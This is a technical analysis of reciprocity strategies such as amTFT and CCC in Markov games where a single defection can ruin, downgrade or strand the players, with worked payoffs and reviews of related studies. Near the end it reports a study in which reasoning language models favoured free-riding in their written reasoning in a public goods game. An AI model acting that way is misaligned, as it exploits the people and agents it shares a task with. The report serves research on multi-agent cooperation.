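The deterrent weakens if the ruined state still gives each player a payoff of x per round. A lone defection would then be worth 5 + 9x, which is less than the 30 from cooperating only if x is below about 2.78. If x were 2.9, both players would be worse off in every later round than if they had cooperated, but the defector would still gain 1.1 overall because the extra 2 comes immediately and the later losses are discounted. For a general discount factor δ, the limit on x is 5 − 2/δ. This reaches zero at δ = 0.4, so players less patient than that would defect even if it ruined them completely.

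An accidental defection does as much damage as a deliberate one. One slip cuts the total of the player who slips from 30 to 5 and the other player's from 30 to 0. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a single-agent trap of the same form, in which an agent earns 1 a round until it takes the wrong action and 0 in every round after that. An agent that knows this rule and reliably carries out its choices can avoid the trap. In the two-player game, each player must also rely on the other never to slip.

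amTFT has no useful response to such a slip. The strategy punishes positive gains, and this gain is negative. In the version with a running debit, Lerer and Peysakhovich add each gain to the total with its sign, so the slip would even count as a credit of 25 to the partner. The theorem's promise of a return to cooperation also becomes empty here, because every policy earns 0 in the ruined state and so every policy counts as cooperative. Strictly, the theorem does not cover the game, since the payoff gap in the ruined state is 0 and the largest deviation gain is also 0, and the gap has to be the larger of the two.

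Punishment can also end cooperation for good. If an amTFT agent in the good state wrongly concludes that its partner has gained from a deviation, it punishes by defecting, and that defection ruins both players. In a version of the game with noisy rewards, the same happens if bad luck pushes a CCC agent's average below its threshold. The game also violates CCC's assumption about mixing, since a single round of punishment against a steady cooperator lowers the agent's own average from 3 to 0.

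### A safe refuge

In the second game, a lone defector earns 5 and then 4 a round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 40 = 41. The deviation gain is therefore 11.

To deter the defection, an amTFT agent would need a punishment that lowers its partner's payoff by more than this. But the partner in the refuge earns 4 a round whatever either player does. The payoff gap there is 0, but the theorem requires a gap of more than 11/0.9 ≈ 12.2. No punishment length k satisfies the inequality, so a program that tried k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it found one would never stop. Grim trigger also fails, because withholding cooperation for ever doesn't lower the partner's payoff.

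This failure is easy to miss if one checks only the good state, where cooperation takes place. Mutual defection there is worth 10, and the payoff gap is 20, well above 12.2.

Although patience usually helps to sustain cooperation, it makes defection more tempting in this game because the refuge gives a higher payoff per round than cooperation does. The deviation gain is (2 − δ) / (1 − δ), which is 3 at δ = 0.5, 11 at δ = 0.9 and 101 at δ = 0.99.

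Two selfish players would both defect in every round. Each wants to reach the refuge, but neither can while the other also defects, so they stay in the good state and earn 1 a round. A player who cooperated to try to end the mutual defection would be the victim for the rest of the game.

Punishment could work again if the victim could still affect what the defector earns in the refuge. The victim would have to be able to hold the defector below about 2.78 a round forever, the same limit as in mutual ruin. Doing so would also have to be part of an equilibrium, because otherwise the defector could expect the victim to give up.

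### A permanent downgrade

In the third game, a lone defector earns 15 at once. The players can then cooperate in the poorer state for 2 a round, so the defection is worth 15 + 0.9 × 20 = 33 and the deviation gain is 3. In the poorer state, the partner loses 1 in each round of mutual defection.

| Rounds of punishment | Discounted loss to the defector | Total from defecting once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 32.10 |
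| 2 | 1.71 | 31.29 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 30.56 |
| 4 | 3.10 | 29.90 |
| For ever | 9.00 | 24.00 |

Four rounds of punishment make the defection unprofitable, if only just.

This game meets both conditions of amTFT's theorem. A lone defection gains 3 in the good state and 1 in the poorer one, so the largest deviation gain is 3 and the payoff gap must exceed 3/0.9 ≈ 3.33 in both states. The gap is 30 − 10 = 20 in the good state and 20 − 10 = 10 in the poorer one. The other condition also holds. A partner who cooperates while the agent is punishing earns less in that round and gains nothing later, so its best reply is to defect until the punishment ends.

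The agent has to use values for the state the players are now in. An agent that overlooked the downgrade would assume both players could return to earning 3 a round. It would estimate the deviation gain at 15 + 27 − 30 = 12 and the loss from each punishment round at 2, and conclude it had to punish for eleven rounds. Both players would then lose about 6.2 in the punishment instead of 3.1.

### Forgiving a defection and restoring what it cost

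In the third game, the amTFT agent punishes its partner for four rounds and then forgives it. Both players return to their cooperative policies, as the theorem guarantees, and cooperate forever. However, they now earn 2 a round and can never return to earning 3.

Forgiving here means resuming the cooperative policy, and restoring means regaining the rewards that policy used to produce. The two coincide in an ordinary repeated game, which may be why it is natural to treat a return to cooperation as a recovery. In a Markov game, players can resume cooperating without regaining those rewards, because the cooperative policies are only the best they can do together from their current state.

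Checking any of the theorem's conditions would not reveal the difference. The payoff gap is the difference between two ways of playing from the same state, so it can stay wide even when the state has got worse. Finding out whether forgiveness also restores the payoffs requires comparing each player's value under mutual cooperation across states. In the third game, this value falls from 30 to 20.

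The loss is also split very unevenly. A partner who defects once and accepts the punishment ends up with 29.90, only a tenth of a point less than it would have had by cooperating. The agent gets −10, then 1 in each of the next four rounds and 2 in every round after that, which comes to 4.90. It would have had 8 if it had not punished. The threat is enough to deter a partner who calculates exactly, but if the partner defects by mistake, the agent takes almost all of the loss.

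Forgiveness still helps after a slip, because each player ends up about 5.9 better off if punishment stops after four rounds than if it continues forever. But the downgrade reduces each player's discounted future reward by another 9, which a forgiving strategy cannot recover.

### How the traps break reward ergodicity

Each of the three games violates CCC's assumption of reward ergodicity, which fails if even one pair of policies earns different average rewards from different starting states. Two players who cooperate in every round average 3 each in all three games if they start in the good state. If they start in the state that follows a defection, they average 0 each in the ruin game, 4 and 0 in the refuge game, and 2 each in the downgrade game.

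Peysakhovich and Lerer's unichain condition is a quick way to look for games where one defection can end cooperation for good. It is easy to check for a given pair of policies by keeping only the arrows that those policies can produce and counting the bottom components. *Multidimensional beyond worst-case and almost-sure problems for mean-payoff objectives* (2015) defines the process as unichain if it has exactly one bottom component. Under constant cooperation, each of the three games has at least two, because players can leave neither the good state nor the trap.

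To show that a game *is* unichain, one has to rule out a second bottom component for every pair of policies. A game with 20 states and four joint actions in each has 4^20, or about a trillion, pairs of deterministic policies. There is probably no general shortcut. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) reports a proof by Tsitsiklis that deciding whether a decision process is unichain is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

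*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) states that a process with deterministic transitions is unichain exactly when any two cycles in its graph share a state. The ruin game fails this test because the loop at the good state and the loop at the ruined state have no state in common. But a game in which the players can easily repair the damage also fails if they can remain in either state. The paper describes the unichain condition as too strict for this reason, and adds that the condition may no longer hold when small processes are joined into a larger one.

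The resource game in *Governing Strategic Dynamics* also fails reward ergodicity, although it has no trap. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, a rich resource stays rich, a poor one stays poor and a collapsed one stays collapsed. The players' average rewards then depend on the starting state, unless all three states give the same rewards. CCC uses this pair of policies to calculate ρ_CD, its average reward while a partner exploits it, so it would have no single threshold to use. A failure of reward ergodicity is therefore a reason to distrust CCC's guarantees in a game, but it does not prove that the game contains a trap.

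A better test for traps is to check which states *some* pair of policies can reach. A process is "communicating" if, for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. It is "weakly communicating" if this holds for all states except those that the players eventually leave for good whatever they do. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) states that the best long-run average in a weakly communicating process is the same from every starting state. For the super-agent, this means that no defection can permanently lower the average that the players could earn together. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that one can verify this condition in polynomial time, so the test is practical even for large games.

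| Condition on the game | What it requires | Three trap games | Resource game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Every pair of policies leads to a single closed set | Fail | Fails |
| Weakly communicating | Some joint play connects all the states where the players can remain | Fail | Passes |

The second test doesn't measure how long a return to cooperation takes or how much is lost along the way, because a long-run average ignores any loss that eventually ends. At δ = 0.9, a reward 50 rounds ahead is worth about half a percent of the same reward now, so a repair that takes 50 rounds is hardly better than no repair. Step 3 of the procedure therefore uses discounted values.

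Researchers who study single learning agents often assume that these problems don't arise. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes work that treats all errors as recoverable, either because the agent is periodically reset or because the environment is communicating. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes a similar point about Atari games, where an agent that loses starts again and so has little reason to be careful. Play in the Pong experiments with amTFT and CCC also resumed after each point, so their good results don't show how either strategy behaves when a defection is irreversible.

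### What a CCC agent does after each trap

In the ruin game, CCC's first guarantee, about steady cooperators, is false once either player has defected, because both averages go to 0. The second guarantee, which limits what a persistent defector can get, fails in the refuge game. Although the agent punishes in every round, its average falls to 0 while the partner averages 4, more than the 1 that mutual punishment gives in the good state. The limit holds only while the players remain in the good state, which the partner has left.

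The outcome is less obvious in the downgrade game. With α = 0.1 the agent's threshold is still 2.7, because the victim's one-off loss of 10 doesn't affect a long-run average. Suppose the players have cooperated for a hundred rounds when the partner slips. The agent's average drops to 2.87, which is still above the threshold, so it keeps cooperating. But cooperation now yields only 2 a round, and after another 25 rounds the average falls below 2.7. The agent then starts to punish its partner, even though the partner has cooperated in every round since the slip.

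In the ordinary repeated game the partner could apologise by letting the agent exploit it for a few rounds, and both would then go back to earning 3. In the poorer state the apology never ends. If the partner always cooperates, the agent earns 2 in rounds when it cooperates and 3 in rounds when it defects. To average 2.7 it has to defect in a fraction f of rounds, where

2(1 − f) + 3f = 2.7

which gives f = 0.7. The partner earns 2 in the remaining 30% of rounds and nothing in the others, so it averages 0.6. It could earn 1 a round by defecting all the time, and a selfish partner would do so. The agent's average then sinks towards 1 and it never cooperates again.

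Two CCC agents also end up defecting against each other for ever. In the poorer state they can earn at most 4 a round between them, but each would need to average 2.7 to keep cooperating. They therefore can't return to cooperation and end up with 1 each, whereas two amTFT agents in the same state could go back to earning 2 each. The second guarantee still holds in this game, since a partner who defects ends up with no more than the payoff from mutual punishment.

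Raising α slightly above 1/3 would solve this by lowering the threshold to just below 2, which the agent could meet in the poorer state. But in the ordinary repeated game, the same agent would tolerate a partner who defected in about a third of all rounds. It would be better to calculate a new threshold and start a new average when the state changes. In the poorer state ρ_CC is 2 and ρ_CD is 0, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 1.8, which mutual cooperation can meet. But an agent that sees only its own rewards may be unable to tell that the downgrade has happened. Peysakhovich and Lerer's version for games of finite length does not make this adjustment either, because its simulated games start from the beginning and the simulated cooperators would never have left the good state.

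## Checking whether costly punishment still leads back to cooperation

In the three trap games, no joint play can bring the good state back. In many other games a defection does damage that the players can undo if they are willing to pay for it. Whether cooperation returns in such a game depends on three separate questions:

- Can some joint play reach the good state again?
- Is the return worth its cost to each player?
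- Does the players' rule for punishing allow them to make the return?

If the answer to any of these is no, cooperation stays lost.

### A damaged state that two players can repair

Suppose the running example has a damaged state instead of a ruined one. Any defection in the good state moves the players there, after they have collected that round's rewards from the table. In the damaged state each player chooses whether to help with repairs:

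- If both help, each pays 1 (a reward of −1), and the good state returns in the next round with probability q.
- If neither helps, each gets 1 and the damage remains.
- If only one helps, that player pays 1, the other gets 1, and the damage remains.

Let R be a player's value in the damaged state if both keep helping until the repair succeeds and then cooperate for ever. It satisfies

R = −1 + 0.9 × [30q + (1 − q)R]

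which gives R = (27q − 1) / (0.1 + 0.9q). Living with the damage is worth 10.

| Chance of success per round (q) | Average rounds of repair | Value of repairing | Total from defecting once in the good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.4 | 14.0 |
| 1/9 | 9 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 17.7 | 20.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22.7 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 26.0 | 28.4 |

Repair is worthwhile only if q is above 1/9. Below that, the players can still reach the good state, and the game passes the weakly communicating test, but they do better by not attempting repair. For a discount factor δ, the threshold is (1 − δ)/δ. Players with δ = 0.99 would repair at any q above about 1%, while players with δ = 0.5 would gain nothing even if repair were certain to work.

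The last column assumes that the players repair the damage when this is worthwhile and otherwise leave it unrepaired. A lone defection is worth less than 30 in every row, so it never leaves the defector better off. An amTFT agent, which punishes only positive gains, would therefore start helping with repairs at once. In this column, an easier repair also weakens the deterrent, because the defector loses less.

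Both players must find the repair worthwhile. Suppose q is 0.5 and each round of repair gives the first player −9 and the second 0. Repairing is then worth 8.2 to the first player and 24.5 to the second, while doing nothing is worth 10 to each. Repairing raises their total from 20 to 32.7, but the first player would rather do nothing. The second player could solve this by transferring slightly more than 1 to the first in each round of repair.

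Even with equal costs, repair is a coordination problem like a stag hunt, where each player does best by matching the other. At q = 0.5, a player whose partner is helping gets 22.7 by helping too and 21.5 by sitting out one round first. If the partner is not helping, the player gets −1 for the round by helping and 1 by sitting out.

Suppose a player thinks there is a probability p that the partner will keep helping, and that otherwise the partner will never help. Helping for one round and then copying the partner is better than never helping if p is above about 14%. But the player could also wait a round to see what the partner does, and helping immediately is better than waiting only if p is above about 61%. Two cautious players could each wait for the other to begin.

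If one player can make the repair alone, at the same cost and with the same chance of success, the repair is still worth 22.7 to the player who makes it, so either player would rather do the work than leave the damage. But the player who lets the other do it gets 26.4.

### Punishing rules that block the return

A grim-trigger agent never helps restore cooperation after a slip, so its partner's future is then worth 10 instead of 22.7. The game allows the players to return to cooperation, and both would gain from it, but the agent's rule prevents it.

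With CCC, the outcome depends on when the slip happens. If its partner slips in the first round, an agent with the earlier threshold of 2.7 has an average of 0, so it follows its punishment policy, which in the damaged state means refusing to help. It then earns 1 a round, so its average can never reach 2.7. If the slip comes after a hundred rounds of cooperation, the average only falls to 2.97. The agent can take part in eight rounds of repair before its average drops below 2.7, and at q = 0.5 the repair nearly always succeeds sooner.

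Lerer and Peysakhovich describe another obstacle of this kind in an early version of the amTFT paper. It arises in the game mentioned earlier, where the cooperative payoff of 0.5^t halves every round and a player who cooperates while the partner defects loses 10. Lerer and Peysakhovich first consider an idealised "oracle" rule, under which the offender has to cooperate while being punished, as it would against tit-for-tat, and so would lose 10 to end the punishment. But all the cooperation still to come is worth less than 2 at the start of the game, and half as much after each round, so the offender never accepts this loss and cooperation never returns.

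This game has no trap, because in any round both players could go back to cooperating and earn the full payoff still available. The approximate rule, amTFT, makes this possible because its punishments end regardless of what the offender does.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lone defector earns 1.5 × 0.5^t in round t, that mutual defection gives both players 0, and that δ is 0.9. A defection in round 0 gains 0.5. One round of punishment reduces the defector's payoff by 0.45 and two rounds reduce it by 0.65, so the punishment must last two rounds to outweigh the gain. It must also last two rounds after a later defection, because the gain and the losses shrink in the same proportion. A player who slips in round 0 ends up with 1.67 under this rule and 1.5 under the oracle rule. Neither rule restores the 10 that the victim lost when its partner slipped.

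The main amTFT theorem does not cover this game. The largest deviation gain is 0.5, so the theorem requires a payoff gap above 0.56 at every state. The gap is 1.82 in round 0 and 0.91 in round 1, but it falls to 0.45 in round 2 and keeps halving. Punishment can still deter a defection in any round, as shown by comparing each deviation gain with the gap at the state that follows. In round 2, for example, a defection gains only 0.125, while the discounted gap in the next round is 0.20.

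Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that if punishment ends regardless of what the offender does, a partner who always defects can exploit the agent again after every punishment. In the ordinary repeated game with two-round punishments, that partner earns 5, 1, 1 over and over, worth about 24.8. The agent earns 0, 1, 1 over and over, worth about 6.3, when it could have had 10 by always defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

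Repeated chances to cooperate can also teach a partner that cooperation brings more reward. In Coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent, and it learned to cooperate. Learners trained against a fixed cooperator or a fixed defector learned to take every coin. The researchers also tried this in Pong, but the training was unstable.

### What slips cost when cooperation can return

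The value of a way back is easiest to see by comparing what accidental defections cost in different games. Assume that in each round of cooperation there is a 1% chance that exactly one player slips, and that this is equally likely to be either of them. No slips occur during punishment or repair, and nobody defects on purpose. (The earlier slip calculation let each player slip independently, so its figures are not directly comparable.)

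In the ordinary repeated game with a two-round punishment, a player's value V satisfies

V = 0.99 × (3 + 0.9V) + 0.01 × (2.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729V)

The 2.5 is the average of the two players' payoffs, 5 and 0, in the round of the slip. The next two terms are the rewards from two rounds of mutual defection. Solving for V gives about 29.6. Under mutual ruin, where both players earn nothing after a slip, the second bracket contains only the 2.5, and V is about 27.5.

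| What follows a slip | Value at 1% a round | Value at 5% a round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (both keep cooperating) | 29.95 | 29.75 |
| Two rounds of punishment | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| Joint repair with q = 0.5 | 29.3 | 26.7 |
| Grim trigger | 28.3 | 23.6 |
| Mutual ruin | 27.5 | 20.5 |

Without slips, every row would be 30. At a 5% slip rate, each player loses 1.8 under two-round punishment and 9.5 under mutual ruin. Most of the 1.8 comes from the punishment, since each player would lose only 0.25 if both ignored the slips. The punishment is still needed to deter deliberate defection, and it does so at both slip rates because two rounds are enough whenever V is above about 21.7.

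Dal Bó and Pujals (2018), in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, prove a more general result about forgiveness in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They study a population in which strategies that earn more than average become more common and players occasionally make mistakes. They ask which strategies can repel an invasion of a certain size, whatever the invaders play, when players are very patient and mistakes are very rare. Grim trigger, always defecting and all other strategies that don't forgive fail this test. They earn less than forgiving strategies after a mistake, and when players are very patient, that difference determines which strategy spreads.

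Win-stay, lose-shift is one strategy that passes their test. A player using it cooperates if both players chose the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a slip, two players who use it both defect for one round and then cooperate again. In the running example, one round of punishment is slightly too short to deter a deliberate defection. The proof also assumes that the payoff table never changes, so it does not show that forgiveness works in a game where a slip can ruin the state.

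### Games that worsen after defection and recover after cooperation

Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, study populations playing games whose payoffs do change. In each state, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner a benefit b, which is larger in state 1 than in state 2. In their main two-player game, mutual cooperation leads to state 1 and any defection leads to state 2, regardless of the current state. With their values of c = 1, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = 1.2, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, while mutual defection gives 0 in both.

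In a simulation, 100 players tended to copy more successful strategies. Each strategy depended only on the current state and the previous round, and players chose the wrong action 0.1% of the time. Players mostly defected when they stayed in one state permanently, whichever state it was. When their actions changed the state, the population quickly moved towards full cooperation.

Win-stay, lose-shift explains much of the difference. Suppose two players use this strategy and one defects once in state 1. The defector earns 2, and then both players defect in state 2 and earn 0. Because they chose the same action, they cooperate in the next round, still in state 2, earn 0.2 each, and then return to state 1. The defector has earned 2.2 over three rounds, but would have earned 3 by cooperating.

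If the game always stayed in state 1, the defector would earn 2, 0 and 1 over three rounds, for a total of 3, the same as from cooperating. If it always stayed in state 2, defecting would earn 1.4 over three rounds and cooperating 0.6. A temporary move to the worse state adds to the punishment, and neither player has to do anything extra to impose it.

In general, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium for patient players in this game when 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c. In a repeated game with a single state, the condition is b ≥ 2c. The state that follows a lone defection doesn't matter, because both players defect in the next round and earn 0 in either state. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated all eight rules in which the players' last actions alone determine the next state. Six of these kept the players mostly in state 1, but only two produced much cooperation. Under those two rules, mutual cooperation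 led to state 1 and mutual defection to state 2.

In another experiment, four players could each contribute 1 to a common pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally among them. The game had five states, and the players went to state 1 if all four had contributed in the previous round, to state 2 if three had, and so on down to state 5 if nobody had.

| Effect of defection on the multiplier | Multiplier in states 1 to 5 | Cooperation rate | Average payoff per round |
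|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 0.54 |
| Gradual | 1.6, 1.45, 1.3, 1.15, 1 | 77% | 0.46 |
| Delayed | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1 | 68% | 0.40 |
| None | 1.6 in every state | 15% | 0.09 |

Players earned the most in the game with the harshest consequences, although its multipliers are never higher than those of the other three games. They could do well despite the harsh consequences because one round of full cooperation always restores state 1. These rates therefore don't show what would happen if the damage were permanent.

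Hilbe and colleagues also varied q, the probability that mutual cooperation in state 2 returned the players to state 1, in a two-player game with b₁ = 1.9 and b₂ = 1.4. At q = 0, state 2 is absorbing and its benefit is too small to make win-stay, lose-shift stable. A population using that strategy resisted an average of 24 new strategies before one replaced it, compared with about 200 for a population of defectors. At q = 1, the win-stay, lose-shift population resisted about 930.

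Cooperation was nevertheless highest at an intermediate q. When the return is certain (q = 1), one strategy exploits win-stay, lose-shift players by taking the higher benefit in one round out of three. It averages 0.77 a round at q = 1 and 0.68 at q = 0.5, while win-stay, lose-shift players earn 0.9 a round among themselves. As in the repair game, a slower return makes defection less attractive.

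In another game, any defection moved the players with probability q to an absorbing state where they earned nothing more. Average payoffs were highest when q was small but positive. With q close to 0, the most common strategy was grim trigger, and a population that used only this strategy earned about a third of the maximum. The discount factor was 0.999, equivalent to a game of about 1,000 rounds, and the first slip by either player came after about 500 rounds. A higher q favoured more forgiving strategies and eventually unconditional cooperation, but slips then ended more games early and payoffs fell.

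A time-out avoids this problem. In the last of these variants, a defection sends both players to a state where they earn nothing, and they return with probability q in each round whatever they do. A defector saves c once but loses b₁ − c in each round of the time-out, which lasts 1/q rounds on average. Unconditional cooperation is therefore stable if q is below (b₁ − c)/c, whereas it is never stable in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The players do not have to punish anyone or coordinate to restore cooperation, but with a longer time-out they also lose more payoff after each accidental defection.

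These results, like the findings on Bayesian tit-for-tat, are about which strategies spread in a population, so they cannot replace a comparison of values in the game at hand.

### Learning agents that never find the way back

Agents that learn by trial and error may fail to return to cooperation even when the game makes it easy. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies such agents in a two-state game with the same transition rule as Hilbe and colleagues' main game. Mutual cooperation leads to the better state, A, and any other outcome leads to B. The agents observe only the current state. A learned policy is stable only if, in every state, the action the agents take has a higher value than the alternative.

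With Hilbe and colleagues' payoffs and δ = 0.9, always cooperating is not stable. A defection saves an agent 1 and leads to one round in the worse state, where the benefit is 0.8 lower, so the discounted loss is only 0.72. Cooperating in A and defecting in B is stable, because one defection in A then ends cooperation permanently. But agents with this policy never recover from a slip, even though one round of mutual cooperation would take them back to A. Win-stay, lose-shift players can recover because they also remember what happened in the previous round.

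*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports a similar problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose environment responds to the players' actions. Agents that care enough about the future can sustain cooperation once they establish it. Mutual defection is also stable, so agents pushed far enough towards it do not return to cooperation. Exploration, in which agents sometimes try actions that don't currently look best, helps cooperation recover. But in a game with a ruined state, the same exploration would eventually cause the defection that ends cooperation for good.

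### Who pays for the punishment

In the running example, players punish by defecting, which can damage the state. Some games have a separate punishing action, such as a fine, that does not change the state. In the ordinary repeated game, a fine of just over 2.2 in the round after a defection would cancel the defector's gain of 2. If the punisher lost the same amount by imposing the fine, its loss in discounted reward would be about 2, compared with 3.42 from two rounds of mutual defection.

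Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, developed a method for deciding when such fines are worth imposing. Each agent learns which of the others' actions most reduce its own reward, and treats these as defections. It fines worse defections more heavily, and fines an agent less often if earlier fines have not reduced that agent's defections. An amTFT agent, by contrast, keeps punishing for the calculated length even if this never changes its partner's behaviour.

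Tang and colleagues tested the method in a five-player public goods game in which each player could contribute 1 to a pool that the game tripled and split equally. Their analysis predicts that agents will learn to cooperate if the fine is above 0.1, whatever it costs to impose. In training, agents reached full cooperation with a fine of 0.3 or more at every cost tested, up to 1.4. With a smaller fine of 0.2, the cost did matter, and agents reached full cooperation only if imposing the fine cost 0.4 or less.

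In Foraging, another of their games, 12 agents collect berries worth 3 points, and some of them can also take forbidden berries worth 4. Taking these reduces the value of the ordinary berries to 1 permanently. Agents using the full method collected 439 points in total, but only 61 without the part that learns to recognise defections. Because agents cannot undo the damage, the high score is evidence that fines can prevent it, but not evidence about recovery. Removing the rule that cuts back ineffective fines barely changed the total, but the total leaves out the cost of the fines, which the rule is meant to reduce.

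Agents may also leave the punishing to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studies this with language models in a repeated public goods game. In each round, the models choose between a group whose members can reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Everyone in the group benefits if punishment increases contributions, but each unit costs the punisher one token, so each member would prefer someone else to pay. According to a summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional models sustained contribution rates of 69% to 94%, while reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series sustained 27% to 63% and explicitly favoured free-riding in their written reasoning.

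Punishment can fail even when agents are willing to pay for it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a public goods game that has an optional punishment stage. Making punishment available raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but the models' contributions fell slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens depending on model size. Models that contributed more were punished more, and how much a model was punished in one round was almost unrelated to how much it punished others in the next. Players in this game can always start contributing again, but punishment that falls mainly on contributors gives them little reason to.

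## Running the checks when the game is known only from learning or simulation

The five-step procedure for finding traps requires the game's full rules. A designer can write these down for a game with three states, but not for Pong, where agents learn from the pixels on the screen. The designer does have a simulator and the policies and values that agents learned by playing in it, which are enough to estimate the deviation gain and the payoff gap. But the estimates are least reliable for events long after a defection and for states that cooperating players never visit, and a trap usually involves both.

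### Simulations that stop too early

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, the amTFT agent estimates the deviation gain by simulated play. If the partner took the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen, the agent sets the gain to zero. Otherwise it simulates B games that start with the partner's actual action and B games that start with the cooperative action. Each game runs for M rounds, and both players follow their cooperative policies after the partner's first action. The estimated gain is the partner's average total reward in the first set of games minus its average in the second.

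This estimate approaches the true gain as B and M grow. Lerer and Peysakhovich add that M rounds are enough if an action can affect payoffs for at most M rounds. In a trap, one action affects payoffs forever, so no finite M meets this condition.

In the safe refuge, a one-round simulation shows only the defector's immediate gain of 2. Each further round adds a discounted 1, because the defector then earns 4 instead of 3. A ten-round simulation therefore gives a gain of about 7.5, while the true gain is 11.

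The error can also go the other way. Suppose that a lone defection pays 5 as usual, and that both players can then go on earning 3 a round for 19 rounds. From the 20th round after the defection they earn nothing, whatever they do. (A fish stock that has stopped breeding might collapse like this.) The true gain is

2 − 3 × 0.9^20 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ −1.65

so the defection hurts the defector. But any simulation of up to 20 rounds shows a gain of 2, and the estimate turns negative only at 28 rounds.

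| Rounds simulated (M) | Estimated gain, safe refuge | Estimated gain, delayed collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 10.6 | −0.4 |
| 50 | 10.9 | −1.5 |
| No limit | 11.0 | −1.65 |

The estimate is too low in one game and too high in the other, so a designer cannot correct it by adding a fixed safety margin.

Both errors change what the agent does. With a debit threshold of 3, an agent that simulates only one or two rounds would ignore a move to the refuge. In the delayed collapse, an agent with a threshold of zero would punish for two rounds to cancel a gain that does not exist, and each player would lose another 3.42 from the few good rounds they have left. A partner who plans with equally short simulations and expects the agent to overlook a gain of 2 would defect and bring about the collapse. The victim would then lose about 6.6, but a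 short simulation would show only the first 3 of that loss.

The agent also uses simulations to choose how long to punish, and these can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the estimated gain. In the refuge, even a short simulation shows that the partner loses nothing, however long the punishment lasts.

Discounting limits how long a simulation has to be. In the running example, the partner's rewards in the two sets of copies can differ by at most 5 in any round. Stopping after M rounds therefore changes the estimate by at most 5 × δ^M / (1 − δ). The next table gives the number of rounds needed to keep this error below 0.1.

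| Discount factor | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59 |
| 0.98 | 388 |
| 0.99 | 848 |

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their Coins agents with a discount factor of 0.98 and their Pong agents with 0.99. At those values a general-purpose simulation takes a lot of computation, which is a good reason to use a shorter one in games where effects end quickly.

The number of copies also matters if the trap is random. Suppose a lone defection leads to mutual ruin with probability 10% and otherwise leaves the players in the good state. The true gain is 2 − 0.1 × 27 = −0.7. With ten copies, there is a 35% chance that none reaches the ruined state, in which case the agent estimates the gain at 2.

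### Values learned from cooperative play

Instead of simulating, an agent can learn a function that predicts the partner's value for each state and action. Lerer and Peysakhovich found this difficult for two reasons. The agent adds up its estimates over many rounds, so even a small bias accumulates. The function must also be accurate for every action the partner might take, but ordinary training makes it accurate only for states and actions that occur under the cooperative policies. In Coins, for example, cooperators never take each other's coins, so the learned value of doing so may be wrong.

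The same problem is severe for a trap that only a defection can open. Two well-trained cooperators never enter the ruined state, so they have no experience of it. A neural network will still estimate its value by extrapolating from states that look similar. If the ruined lake looks like the healthy one, the network may value the ruined lake at close to 30.

A bias in the learned function can do harm even if the partner never defects. Suppose the partner cooperates in a slightly different way from the one the agent expects, and the function overstates the gain from each of the partner's moves by 0.05. The debit then passes a threshold of 3 after about 60 rounds. In the ordinary repeated game the agent would punish for a few rounds and resume cooperating, but in the mutual ruin game its first punishment would end cooperation for good.

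Lerer and Peysakhovich got better value estimates in Coins by adding a second stage of training. They fixed the partner's policy to the cooperative one it had already learned and had the learner mix cooperative, selfish and random behaviour, so that it visited states cooperators avoid. The resulting estimates were good enough to maintain cooperation, though simulation still worked better.

This remedy would miss some traps. In the resource game with rich, poor and collapsed states, a rich resource becomes poor only if both players defect. If every training game starts with a rich resource and the partner always cooperates, the learner never sees the other two states. An amTFT agent would still need values for those states, because both players defect during a punishment.

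### Agents that wait for the damage to show

A CCC agent does not have to predict the results of each action, but because it relies on its own past rewards, it is slow to notice a defection that harms it late or only occasionally.

Peysakhovich and Lerer demonstrated the second case with a risky version of the Pong Player's Dilemma. When one player scores, the other loses 2/p points with probability p and nothing otherwise, rather than always losing 2 points as in the standard game. The experiment used p = 0.1, so a player lost 20 points about one time in ten. The expected loss is the same in both versions, so the researchers reused the policies they had trained on the standard game. Each game lasted 1,000 steps.

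The partner's incentive to cooperate with CCC fell from 3.3 to −5.7, so the partner now did better by defecting. With amTFT, the incentive hardly changed, from 2.6 to 2.5. Defectors also took more from CCC agents, whose safety score dropped from −4.6 to −12.2, while amTFT's rose from −5.2 to −3.1.

A defector can score several times before it affects the agent's rewards. The chance that seven points in a row cause the agent no loss is 0.9^7, or about 48%. An amTFT agent evaluates the action itself, so it does not have to wait for a loss.

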